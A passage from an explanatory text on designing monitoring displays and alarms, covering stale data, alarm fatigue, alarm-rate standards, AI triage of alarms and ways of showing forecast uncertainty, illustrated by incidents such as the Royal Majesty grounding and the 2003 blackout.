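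Designers should therefore measure the state of the equipment rather than the command. In the invented control room, each valve could have one switch that trips when the valve is fully open and another that trips when it is fully shut. If the valve takes ten seconds to move, the screen shows "closing" for ten seconds after the command and "closed" only once the second switch trips. If neither switch has tripped by then, or both have, the valve is stuck or a switch is broken, and the screen should show the valve's position as unknown.

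### The Royal Majesty and the age of a position

A display on the Royal Majesty showed its officers a position within 200 metres of the planned track when the ship was about 17 miles to the west. Unlike the lamp at Three Mile Island, the GPS receiver did signal a problem. It chirped for one second when it lost the satellites, then showed "SOL" and "DR" for the rest of the voyage, meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning.

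According to the NTSB, these letters were very small, on a screen 3 inches high, and the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console. The officers understood the letters and had seen them before, but all testified that they did not see them during their watches. The installer had also not used the receiver's connection for a louder external alarm.

The receiver marked its position data as invalid when it sent them to the autopilot. But STN Atlas, the manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to check for those marks, because the company's designers expected a GPS receiver without satellite signals to send blank fields instead.

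Other instruments could have revealed the error. The Loran-C receiver gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found that regular comparisons with it should have exposed the discrepancy. The officers' hourly plots on a paper chart could not expose it because they used positions from the same GPS. The depth alarm should have been set to 3 metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, a setting meant for harbours. At 3 metres, it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

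An even clearer sign was that the ship's automatic log recorded a speed of exactly 12.7 knots from the first afternoon until the ship reached Boston, including the 23 hours it was stuck on the shoal. Real measurements nearly always vary a little, so software can flag a reading that has stayed exactly the same for too long.

A second instrument only helps if a person or software compares it with the first. In a similar grounding in the Nautical Institute's *Cross Checking Positions*, the ship had two independent GPS sets. The set feeding the electronic chart lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, and none of the navigators properly identified the change. The chart showed the ship on its planned track, about 20 miles from land, while the wind pushed it closer to shore.

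A display should show the age of its data, counted from the last real measurement. On the Royal Majesty, the position on the screen was moments old because the receiver kept recalculating it, but the last satellite position was 33 hours old when the ship ran aground. A label reading "Last satellite fix: 33 hours ago" beside the position on the main console would have been much harder to miss than two letters in the chart room.

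Each measurement needs its own age limit, after which its tile turns grey, because some measurements can change faster than others. At Station 88, a motor current reading from an hour ago is still useful because the current rises by only about 2 amps a day. Outlet pressure needs a limit shorter than an hour because a pump can stop in seconds.

### The 2003 blackout and the empty alarm list

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working just after 14:14, before any of the company's lines had failed. It stalled while processing one alarm, and the data queued behind it piled up until they overflowed. The operators saw no new alarms, and nothing on their screens showed that the software had failed. At 15:05, the company's high-voltage lines began to fail as they touched overgrown trees.

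The main server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, some of the control room's paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid values, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed.

Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08. Their diagnostic checks showed that all the expected programs were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. They didn't check with the operators, and learned about the alarms only when an operator told them at 15:42. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body that sets grid reliability standards, more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. By about 15:46, the only way to prevent the blackout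 was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that might have been too late.

Working alarms might not have been enough. Neighbouring grid companies and a power plant had telephoned about possible line failures, but the operators discounted the calls because they conflicted with what was on their screens. The Task Force also found the operators poorly prepared for emergencies. Still, an operator who knew the alarms had failed would have had good reason to believe the callers, and could have checked the readings by hand, since most of the underlying data was still arriving correctly.

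FirstEnergy's system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. The usual solution is to require a regular signal that the system is working, called a heartbeat. In the invented control room, a dummy station could send a reading above its limit once a minute, and a separate computer could check that the alarm system produces the matching test alarm. After three minutes without a test alarm, the screen would cover the alarm list with a grey bar reading "Alarms not working since 14:14".

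The test has to pass through the whole chain, like a fault injected to test a display. A check that the program is running has the same flaw as the lamp at Three Mile Island, because a program can run without doing its job. The checking computer should also be separate from the alarm servers and their backup, since a fault can spread from a server to its backup, as it did in Ohio.

A lack of alarms can be a sign that the alarm system has failed. If the 200 stations normally produce six alarms an hour at random times, the chance of an hour with none is *e*⁻⁶, or about one in 400. An operator who sees none for an hour should suspect the alarm system before concluding that everything is fine. At a quieter plant with one alarm a day, an hour without alarms is normal, and only a heartbeat signal will reveal the fault.

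### Keeping "unknown" as a status

A grey tile is of little use if the combined panel above it is green. Microsoft's *How to Create a Dependency Rollup Monitor* describes three ways to treat a component that the software can't monitor: count it as an error, count it as a warning, or ignore it. Ignoring it removes a station from the panel just when the station may be in trouble. Counting it as an error is safer, but an operator who keeps finding that "errors" are lost radio links may stop checking them. With any of these settings, the operator can't tell from the combined colour that data is missing.

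It's better to give the combined panel an "unknown" status of its own, and to use it whenever the missing data could change the answer. Suppose the panel turns red when *k* stations are faulty. If *r* stations are known to be faulty and *u* are unknown, then:

- if *r* is at least *k*, the panel is red, whatever the unknown stations are doing;
- if *r* + *u* is less than *k*, the panel is not red, even if all the unknown stations are faulty;
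- otherwise, the panel is unknown.

If the limit *k* is five, the panel stays green with one faulty station and three unknown ones, but its status becomes unknown with one faulty station and 12 unknown ones. The worst-of rule sets *k* to 1, so a single unknown station stops the panel from being green.

A worst-of panel is too strict for a large system. If each of the 200 radio links is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least one station is unknown 87% of the time, so the panel would rarely be green. The practical solution is to show counts beside the colour, such as "1 faulty, 2 unknown, 197 healthy". An increase from two unknown stations to 12 is then visible even if the colour doesn't change.

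Some parts of a system have no sensors, so software has to infer their status from other parts. SUSE's *Derived State monitor* does this by taking the worst status among the connected components, using only directly observed statuses. This precaution is sensible because if two parts could each take their colour from the other, both might stay red after the original fault had gone.

The screen should also show why data is missing. A station that a crew has switched off for maintenance needs no action, while one that has unexpectedly stopped reporting may need a visit. Software that someone has switched off and forgotten can look healthy. On the day of the 2003 blackout, an analyst at MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in FirstEnergy's region, was fixing the program that estimates the state of the grid. He turned off the trigger that ran it every five minutes, got a good result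 at 13:00, then went to lunch without turning the trigger back on. Nobody noticed until about 14:40, by which time the program had missed 20 scheduled runs.

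## Setting alarms that people will still answer

An alarm is a signal that requires a timely response from a person. If nobody needs to act, or nobody could act in time, the message belongs in a log or on a maintenance list. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the plant's condition gets worse. The rising current at Station 88 should therefore produce a job for the maintenance crew, since the pump has a week left. If the pump stops and the tank it fills holds two hours of water, the operator needs an alarm.

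Many control rooms raise alarms for much less. When alarms were lights on a wall panel, each one needed space and wiring, and engineers who wanted a new one often had to give up an old one. On a computer, adding an alarm takes a few keystrokes. Installers got into the habit of setting one alarm at 20% of a measurement's range and another at 80%. In the invented control room, with 12 measurements at each of 200 stations, that habit would create 4,800 alarms.

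### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

The share of alarms that are true depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real faults that raise an alarm. Specificity is the share of checks on a healthy system that raise no alarm. The base rate is the share of all checks that coincide with a real fault.

Suppose the control room's software makes 10,000 checks a day, or 50 per station, and 10 of them coincide with a real fault. If sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the software catches 9.5 of the 10 faults on average. It also raises about 500 false alarms, 5% of the other 9,990 checks. Only about 2% of the day's 509 alarms are true.

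In general, with base rate *p*, sensitivity *a* and specificity *b*, the share of alarms that are true is

*a* × *p* / (*a* × *p* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*))

A more sensitive detector would barely help here. Even if it caught all 10 faults, 98% of the alarms would still be false. Raising specificity to 99.9% cuts false alarms to 10 a day and raises the share of true alarms to about 49%. Specificity has such a large effect because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 999 to one.

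Computer security teams work with even lower base rates. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson considered a network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from an attack. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000 still raises one false alarm for every two true ones.

An alarm can also be correct but useless. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed analysts who watch for attacks on company networks. Most of the alarms that analysts called false were triggered by real events with an innocent explanation, such as unusual but legitimate activity by the organisation's own staff. An engineer testing whether the detector works as designed would count these alarms as true, but that doesn't help the analyst who has to open them.

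### How people respond to false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the loss of trust after false alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect, in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again, while measuring signs of fear such as heart rate. They reacted less strongly the second time. But an operator who feels calm may still check the pump.

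In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured how often students answered alarms while working on a demanding task. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, so those with 25% true alarms answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

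Matching the rate like this is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike, because if one is worth answering, so are the rest. Graded alarms, which show how likely a fault is, would give the operator a reason to choose between them. Even when only about 2% of alarms are true, an operator finds one fault for every 54 answered. If each takes a minute, that is less than an hour of work per fault, which may be worthwhile for a town's water supply. Ignoring such alarms is understandable but probably a mistake, unless answering them takes time away from something more important.

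Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, separates compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when the alarm is silent. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested how false alarms and missed faults affect each. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them watch for faults. Missed faults reduced only reliance, as one would expect. False alarms reduced compliance and, unexpectedly, reliance too, and they hurt overall performance more than missed faults did.

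Meyer's distinction matters for a summary display because trusting an empty alarm list is a form of reliance. An operator who gets few alarms, nearly all of them true, has good reason to trust an empty list, but will also be slower to find a fault that the detector misses.

Studies of professionals at work disagree about how strong the cry-wolf effect is. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) analysed 210 hours of video from a children's hospital, covering 36 nurses. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This fits the cry-wolf effect, although a busy shift could cause both the alarms and the delays.

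Wickens and colleagues found something different in 2009, when they examined 495 alerts from a system that warns American air traffic controllers about aircraft on conflicting courses. About 45% of the alerts were false. Control centres with more false alerts had more unanswered ones, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert. A plausible explanation for the difference is that controllers watch the traffic themselves and can check an alert against it. An operator with a green panel and an alarm list has much less information for judging whether an alarm is true.

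### Counting alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). Most of the 2,558,760 alarms appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those two beds alone.

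Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms, using a written protocol and all seven available traces of the heart's electrical activity. They found that 88.8% were false. One patient with a weak signal in most of the traces accounted for 5,725 of the alarms, but the false alarm rate was high among the other patients too. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the rest must have been false.

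Many of the true alarms also needed no treatment. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. Including false alarms, about one in 300 tachycardia alarms reached that threshold.

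Settings caused some of the excess alarms. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135, while the hospital's default alarm limit was 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Other hospitals have reported similar problems, though they count differently. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital. It also cites a week-long count in a children's intensive care unit, where 68% of 2,176 alarms were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives a range of 86% to 99.5% for the share of alarms that are false, so the San Francisco figure is near the low end. According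 to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

### Milford Haven, Longford and Washington

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff spent about five hours trying to keep part of the plant running before an explosion injured 26 people. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read each alarm, work out its cause and respond.

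The alarms were only one of several causes identified in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. The screens gave no overview of the process, maintenance was inadequate, and the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences. HSE concluded that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Fewer alarms might have helped them notice that the valve indication was wrong, though they might not have needed the alarms if it had been correct. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that a later study for HSE found that the alarm problems at Texaco were widespread in industry.

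At Milford Haven, too many alarms went off at once. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, operators had got used to ignoring alarms on ordinary days. Explosions there on 25 September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG, an oil industry group that works on human performance, gives the normal rate as 300 to 400 alarms a day. One incident produced 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, so it lasted about 12 hours.

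In June 2009 a train in Washington, DC, hit a stopped train because a faulty track circuit had failed to detect it. The control system alerted dispatchers to faulty track circuits, but it did so about 8,000 times a week, or once every 76 seconds. The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers. Designers therefore can't assume people will respond to a fault just because it triggers an alarm.

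### Where the alarm-rate targets came from

The best-known targets come from EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by a British association of industrial equipment users. It draws heavily on HSE's research after Milford Haven. It recommends an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The 1999 edition classified average rates roughly as follows:

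| Alarms per ten minutes, normal operation | Classification |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |

The guide rated 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. Milford Haven had about 250 alarms per ten minutes.

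The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and drew partly on EEMUA 191. The international standard IEC 62682 then extended ISA-18.2, so agreement between the three is weak evidence that the numbers are right. The two later standards mostly cover procedures for choosing alarms, documenting the reason for each, and reviewing them after installation. EEMUA has also revised its guide since 1999, and *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition.

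When EEMUA published its targets, plants were far from meeting them. An HSE survey had found an average of about five alarms every ten minutes. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) describes a later attempt to check the target for upsets against what people can do. Researchers watched videos of operators handling simulated upsets and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. Earlier work suggested that people should be busy for no more than 80% of the available time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives 61 seconds per alarm, or about ten alarms in ten minutes.

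This makes the target for upsets reasonable, but it came five years after the target, and it measures how fast people work rather than whether they prevent accidents. It also doesn't explain the target for normal operation. One alarm every ten minutes would keep an operator busy about 8% of the time, and two would keep them busy about 16%. The choice between them seems to be a judgement about how much time operators need for other work.

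Reising and Montgomery also collected data from 37 operators' consoles, mostly in North American refineries and chemical plants. About a third met the target for normal operation, and the average was 2.3 alarms every ten minutes. Only two came close to the target for upsets, perhaps because neither had a serious upset during the data collection. Twenty-four of the 37 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms. Industry as a whole was probably doing worse, because companies had better data from their better-performing consoles.

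An average alarm rate can also hide an alarm flood. The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines a flood as a period with more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. A console with 144 alarms a day falls within EEMUA's band for a manageable average even if they all arrive in the same hour, so companies usually track floods separately. In an example table published by Emerson, which makes control systems, the target is for fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods to have more than ten alarms, and action is needed above 5%.

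The same table sets the limit for action at 432 alarms a day per operator. Longford's operators routinely ignored alarms at 300 to 400 a day, which would have been below that limit even if one operator had received them all. A rate target doesn't measure whether alarms are true or useful, and a manager could meet one by deleting alarms at random.

### Raising a limit

Raising a limit is the simplest way to reduce alarms. For the patient with a heart rate of 130 to 135, a limit of 150 would have stopped nearly all the heart-rate alarms, but it would also have hidden a real rise to 148.

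Suppose each station in the invented control room has an alarm set at 80 amps. Station 31 has been running at 82 amps for a year, so the designer raises its alarm limit to 88 amps. This ends the false alarms, but the safety switch still stops the motor at 90 amps. If the current at Station 31 rose as fast as at Station 88, the operator would get less than a day's warning, compared with 4.7 days at Station 88, where the alarm limit is still 80 amps.

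The software should therefore keep checking the old limit silently and log every crossing, along with how high the reading went and what happened next. After a few months, the designer can see whether any real fault started between the two limits. A raised limit can also stay in place after the reason for it has passed. Drew and colleagues suggest that when a patient's heart rate returns to normal, the monitor should offer to restore the default.

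### Waiting before sounding

A delay removes alarms for conditions that end on their own. One cardiac unit in San Francisco had 6,196 alarms in a month for changes in a part of the heart trace that can indicate poor blood supply. Only 9% lasted more than a minute, the time needed for such a change to count as a sign of poor blood supply. A one-minute delay would have removed the rest.

Choosing a delay is harder for tachycardia. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the 168 true alarms. A 30-second delay would have removed 93%, but the 12 remaining episodes were all life-threatening, and staff would have heard about each one half a minute late. Drew and colleagues therefore rejected the longer delay, even though it matches the treatment guideline.

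In the control room, the software could repeat each failed check a minute later and sound an alarm only if it fails again. If the errors are independent, false alarms fall from 500 a day to 25 and true alarms from 9.5 to 9.0, so the share of alarms that are true rises from 2% to about 27%. The real gain would be smaller, because a blocked sensor will probably give the same wrong reading a minute later.

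Delays can also hide a fault that comes and goes. If a patient's oxygen level falls below the limit once a minute for 14 seconds, a 15-second delay prevents every alarm, although the level is too low for almost a quarter of the time. The software should log the number and total length of the episodes too short to trigger the alarm, and raise an alarm when the total gets too large.

### Combining related alarms

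When a power line fails and stops eight pumping stations, each station might raise four alarms: no power, motor stopped, low flow and low pressure. One fault would then produce 32 alarms in a few seconds. The software can replace them with "Line 14: 8 stations stopped", which is more informative than the full list.

A group alarm can hide a second fault. Suppose the power returns and seven stations restart, but the eighth has a burst pipe. If the group alarm clears when the power comes back, the operator won't know about the eighth station. The alarm should stay open until every station has recovered, and its text should change to "Line 14: 1 station still stopped". The software should also keep the 32 original alarms with their start and end times. An investigator can then see whether the pressure at the eighth station fell before the power failed, which would mean the power cut didn't cause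 the drop.

### Silencing an alarm for a while

Operators often need to silence an alarm they already know about, such as one that a crew may trigger dozens of times during maintenance. But a different fault may occur while the alarm is silenced, or nobody may turn it back on. Staff also expect alarms during planned work and may explain away a real one, as Nokia's engineers did at Optus.

The longer an alarm is silenced, the more likely it is that a new fault will occur in that time. If a station develops a new fault once every 100 days on average, the chance of one during an eight-hour silence is about 0.3%. If somebody forgets to turn the alarm back on for 30 days, the chance is about 26%.

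Every silenced alarm should have an expiry time, and the screen should show how many alarms are silent and which has been silent longest. The log should record who silenced each alarm, why, and any reading that would have set it off while it was silent. A second alarm, set at a more serious limit, can stay active, so that silencing a warning at 80 amps doesn't also silence one at 88.

### Letting software decide which alarms to show

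Automatic triage software ranks alarms, or closes those it classifies as false, before a person sees them. It may use fixed rules or a trained AI model. It works best when it uses information that the original alarm did not use. In the San Francisco data, 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart occurred while heartbeats were visible in at least one of the seven traces. Software that checked all seven could have avoided most of these alarms.

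Drew and colleagues want monitors to count smaller signals as heartbeats, down to the minimum in the American standard, but this carries a risk. The standard sets a minimum because the heart's upper chambers can go on producing small signals after the lower ones, which pump blood to the body, have stopped. If the software counted these signals as heartbeats, the alarm would not sound during a cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues suggest checking the smaller signals against the pulse in the patient's blood pressure or oxygen readings, which would reduce this risk.

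Accuracy figures for triage can be misleading. Suppose an AI model reviews the control room's 509 daily alarms and closes 95% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. The operator sees about 34 alarms instead of 509. The model closes 475 alarms a day, and 99.9% of those are false, so its decisions look almost perfect. But it also hides one in 20 of the real faults that the detector caught, or about one every two days.

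Checking a random sample of closed alarms would find this problem only slowly. If an engineer reviews 20 a day, or about 4% of them, a wrongly closed one will turn up about once every 50 days. Feeding the model recordings of known faults is quicker. If it closes none of the alarms from 100 varied recordings, it probably hides fewer than 3% of such faults. The recordings can only cover kinds of fault that someone has thought of, so the company should also compare repair records and customer complaints with the closed alarms. To do this, it has to keep every closed alarm, along with the data the model saw and the version of the model that closed it. A trial that reports only how many alarms the model closed, or how much time it saved, leaves out the most important safety figure, which is the share of real faults the model hid.

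### Whether fewer alarms make a system safer

When alarms are removed, people may answer a larger share of those that remain, but they will hear about fewer real faults. The table shows the possible results in the invented control room, with 10 real faults a day. The fourth column assumes that the share of alarms operators answer matches the share that are true, as it did for most of Bliss's students. The last column assumes that they answer every alarm.

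| Sensitivity and specificity | Alarms a day | Share true | Faults answered a day, matching | Faults answered a day, answering all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 509 | 2% | 0.2 | 9.5 |
| 95% and 99.9% | 19 | 49% | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| 80% and 99.9% | 18 | 44% | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 10% and 99.9% | 11 | 9% | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If operators match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real, removing hundreds of false alarms is worth some loss of sensitivity. If they answer every alarm, like conscientious controllers with time to spare, the same change only makes the system miss more faults. The last row has the fewest alarms and the worst results under either assumption, so a fall in the number of alarms doesn't by itself show that a system has become safer.

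Field studies have mostly counted alarms. Drew and colleagues point out that earlier studies of alarm delays, one of which estimated a 70% reduction in alarms, did not measure what happened to patients. Their own study can't provide a rate of missed events either. The monitors sounded several alarms before each of the 17 cardiac or respiratory arrests, which is reassuring, but 17 arrests is a small sample.

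Andreas Taenzer and colleagues (2010) did measure harm when they introduced continuous oxygen monitoring on an orthopaedic ward in New Hampshire. To keep alarms rare, they set the limit at 80% oxygen saturation, well below the 90% that the San Francisco hospital used. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patients discharged, and transfers to intensive care also fell. However, the ward had no continuous monitoring before, so the study compared a few alarms with almost none. It shows that a monitor with few alarms can help patients, but not that the same ward would have done worse with a limit of 90%.

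The case for removing alarms is strongest when staff wouldn't act on them anyway. The San Francisco hospital silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which guidelines say not to treat. This was expected to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. None of the month's 4,361 alarms for this rhythm was associated with an arrest. Because they came from only 99 patients, that result is compatible with a risk of up to 3% per patient. It would put the risk below about one in 1,450 per alarm only if the alarms were independent. The guideline is therefore a better reason for the change than the month's data, and the hospital would need to keep recording the silenced alarms to find out whether any of them mattered.

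## Showing how uncertain a figure is

Status colours and alarms are set as if a figure were exact, which can mislead an operator even when the figure is inside its limit. Suppose the software in the invented control room forecasts that tomorrow's peak demand at Station 12 will be 92% of what its pumps can deliver. The tile is green because the forecast is below 100%. But if errors in such forecasts follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the limit is 1.6 standard deviations above the forecast, and demand has about a 5.5% chance of passing 100%. If the forecast were the same every day, the station would run short on one or two days a month.

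Station 40 has a forecast of 96%, but its demand is easier to predict, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Its chance of running short is about 2.3%, less than half that of Station 12. An operator who sorted the stations by forecast would wrongly treat Station 40 as the greater risk.

Whether a 5.5% chance of a shortage is worth acting on depends on the costs. If a standby pump costs £200 a day to run and would prevent a shortage that costs £10,000, it is worth running whenever that chance is above 2%. The operator can't make that comparison from a green tile or the number 92.

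To show how uncertain a figure is, a designer has to estimate its error, check that estimate against actual outcomes, work out the resulting error in any totals, and then choose a display. The display gets most of the attention, but even a good one will mislead readers if the error estimate is bad.

### Estimating the error from past forecasts

The simplest method is to keep every forecast and compare it with the outcome. If demand was at least 8 points above the forecast on 20 of the last 365 days, the chance of that happening tomorrow is about 5.5%. This estimate doesn't require the designer to assume that the errors follow a bell curve. Past errors also include the effects of imprecise sensors, smoothing and missing stations, as long as the recorded outcomes are right. If one faulty meter supplies both the forecast's input data and the recorded outcome, its error may cancel out and make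 the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

A single error figure can understate the uncertainty on the days when a shortage is most likely. Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 4 points on ordinary days and 10 on the hottest tenth of days, which works out to about 5 over the whole year. If the forecast is 92%, the chance of a shortage is about 2% on an ordinary day and 21% on a hot one. The designer should estimate the error separately for hot days if the records include enough of them.

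### Checking stated chances against outcomes

Forecasts have good calibration if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. To check this, the designer groups past forecasts by the stated chance and counts how often the event happened. Suppose the control room's software has made 1,000 forecasts of whether a pump will need a repair within a month:

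| Stated chance | Forecasts | Repairs expected | Repairs needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 33 | 5.5% |
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 75 | 30% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 48 | 48% |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 30 | 60% |

The 5% and 50% forecasts are fine. The 20% forecasts are too low, and the 80% forecasts are too high. If the repairs are independent, chance is unlikely to explain either error, because both counts are more than three standard deviations from the expected number. With only ten forecasts of 80%, six repairs instead of eight would be little evidence of a problem, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer about one time in eight.

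The designer could correct the software by showing 30% where it now shows 20%, and 60% where it now shows 80%. The new figures should then be checked on later forecasts, because a correction always looks good on the data it came from.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless. Software that gave every pump an 18.6% chance of repair would be perfectly calibrated here, because 186 of the 1,000 forecasts ended in a repair, but it wouldn't help anyone decide where to send a crew. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, accounts for both calibration and usefulness. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated chance and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The software in the table scores 0.125 and the constant forecast scores 0.151, so the software's forecasts are more informative even though they are less well calibrated.

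A table for all pumps can also hide opposite errors. If half of the pumps with a 20% forecast are at hill stations, where 35% need a repair, and half are at lowland stations, where 5% do, the combined rate is 20%, so the forecasts look accurate. The designer should make separate tables for the groups that matter, as with failure rates.

A forecast that comes with a range can be checked in an equivalent way, by counting how often the outcome falls inside the range. If a supposed 90% range contains the outcome only 70% of the time and the errors are normally distributed, the true standard deviation is about 1.6 times the claimed one. For Station 12, that would mean a standard deviation of 8 points instead of 5, and a 16% chance of running short.

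### Why a confidence score is not a probability

Many AI models attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer. A model that classifies motor sounds might give "worn bearing" a score of 0.95. Often this is only the result of a formula that makes the scores for all possible answers add up to 1, so it may not be the 95% chance it looks like.

Training can make these models' scores too high. It rewards a model for putting a high score on the right answer, so even after the model classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its result by raising the scores further. It may then give equally high scores in new cases that it gets wrong. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the confidence of many image and text classifiers was well above their accuracy.

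They also found that a simple correction called temperature scaling often works well. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before the formula turns them into scores. If the raw outputs for "worn bearing" and "healthy" are 4 and 1, the usual formula gives "worn bearing" a score of 0.95. Dividing both outputs by 2 lowers that score to 0.82. The engineer chooses the constant that makes the scores fit a set of known cases. The answers stay in the same order, so the model makes the same diagnoses with less confidence.

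The correction applies only to cases like the ones used to choose it. If the company installs a new kind of pump, the old calibration table provides no evidence about that pump's scores. Until there are enough outcomes to make a new table, labeling the number a "score" and leaving out the percent sign is safer.

### How errors combine in a total

Suppose the software forecasts demand at all 200 stations, each with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and adds up the forecasts. The total's error depends on whether the stations' errors tend to go the same way. Correlation measures this, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if they move together exactly. For *n* forecasts, each with a standard deviation of *σ*, and a correlation of *ρ* between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

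*σ* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If the region's supply exceeds the total forecast by 50 units, the chance of a shortage is as follows:

| Correlation | Total's error (units) | Chance of a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.02% |
| 0.01 | 24 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 65 | 22% |
| 1 | 200 | 40% |

Independent errors mostly cancel, because some stations use more than expected and others use less. But on an unexpectedly hot day, nearly all of them use more. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to see in a graph of two stations' errors. Yet it makes the error in the total more than four times as large as it would be if the errors were independent, because 200 stations form 19,900 pairs. A designer who assumes independence would estimate the chance of a shortage at one in 5,000 when it is actually more than one in five.

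Adding more stations barely reduces the error of the average when the forecasts' errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the average of 200 forecasts has an error of 0.07 units, and the average of 2,000 has an error of 0.02. If the correlation is 0.1, the error is about 0.32 units in both cases.

Adding up the ends of the stations' ranges overstates the uncertainty of the total unless all the errors move together. If each of 200 stations has a range of 2 units either way, the total's range becomes 400 units either way, and operators may reasonably ignore a range that wide. It's best to record the errors of the total itself. If past totals have typically been wrong by 65 units, that figure already includes any correlation between the stations' errors.

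### Five ways to show the same forecast

The designer can now choose how to show Station 12's forecast:

| Display | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 92%, with a 90% range of 84% to 100% | People may treat the ends as hard limits |
| Probability | 5.5% chance of passing 100% | It applies to one limit only |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots along a scale, one of them beyond 100% | It takes up space and is unfamiliar |
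| Graded alarm | "Shortage possible" | The lowest grade may be easy to ignore |
| Words | "Shortage very unlikely" | Readers give the words different values |

A quantile dotplot shows a forecast as a fixed number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so an operator can estimate the risk of crossing a limit by counting the dots beyond it. If the limit changes, the operator can count again from the new one, whereas a single probability would need to be recalculated.

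*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such displays lead to better decisions. The 408 participants, recruited online, used a version of a real bus-arrival app. In one scenario, they were watching television at home before taking a bus to brunch. They earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute waiting at the stop. In each of 40 rounds, they saw a new forecast, chose when to go to the stop, and learned whether they had caught the bus. The coins determined part of their pay.

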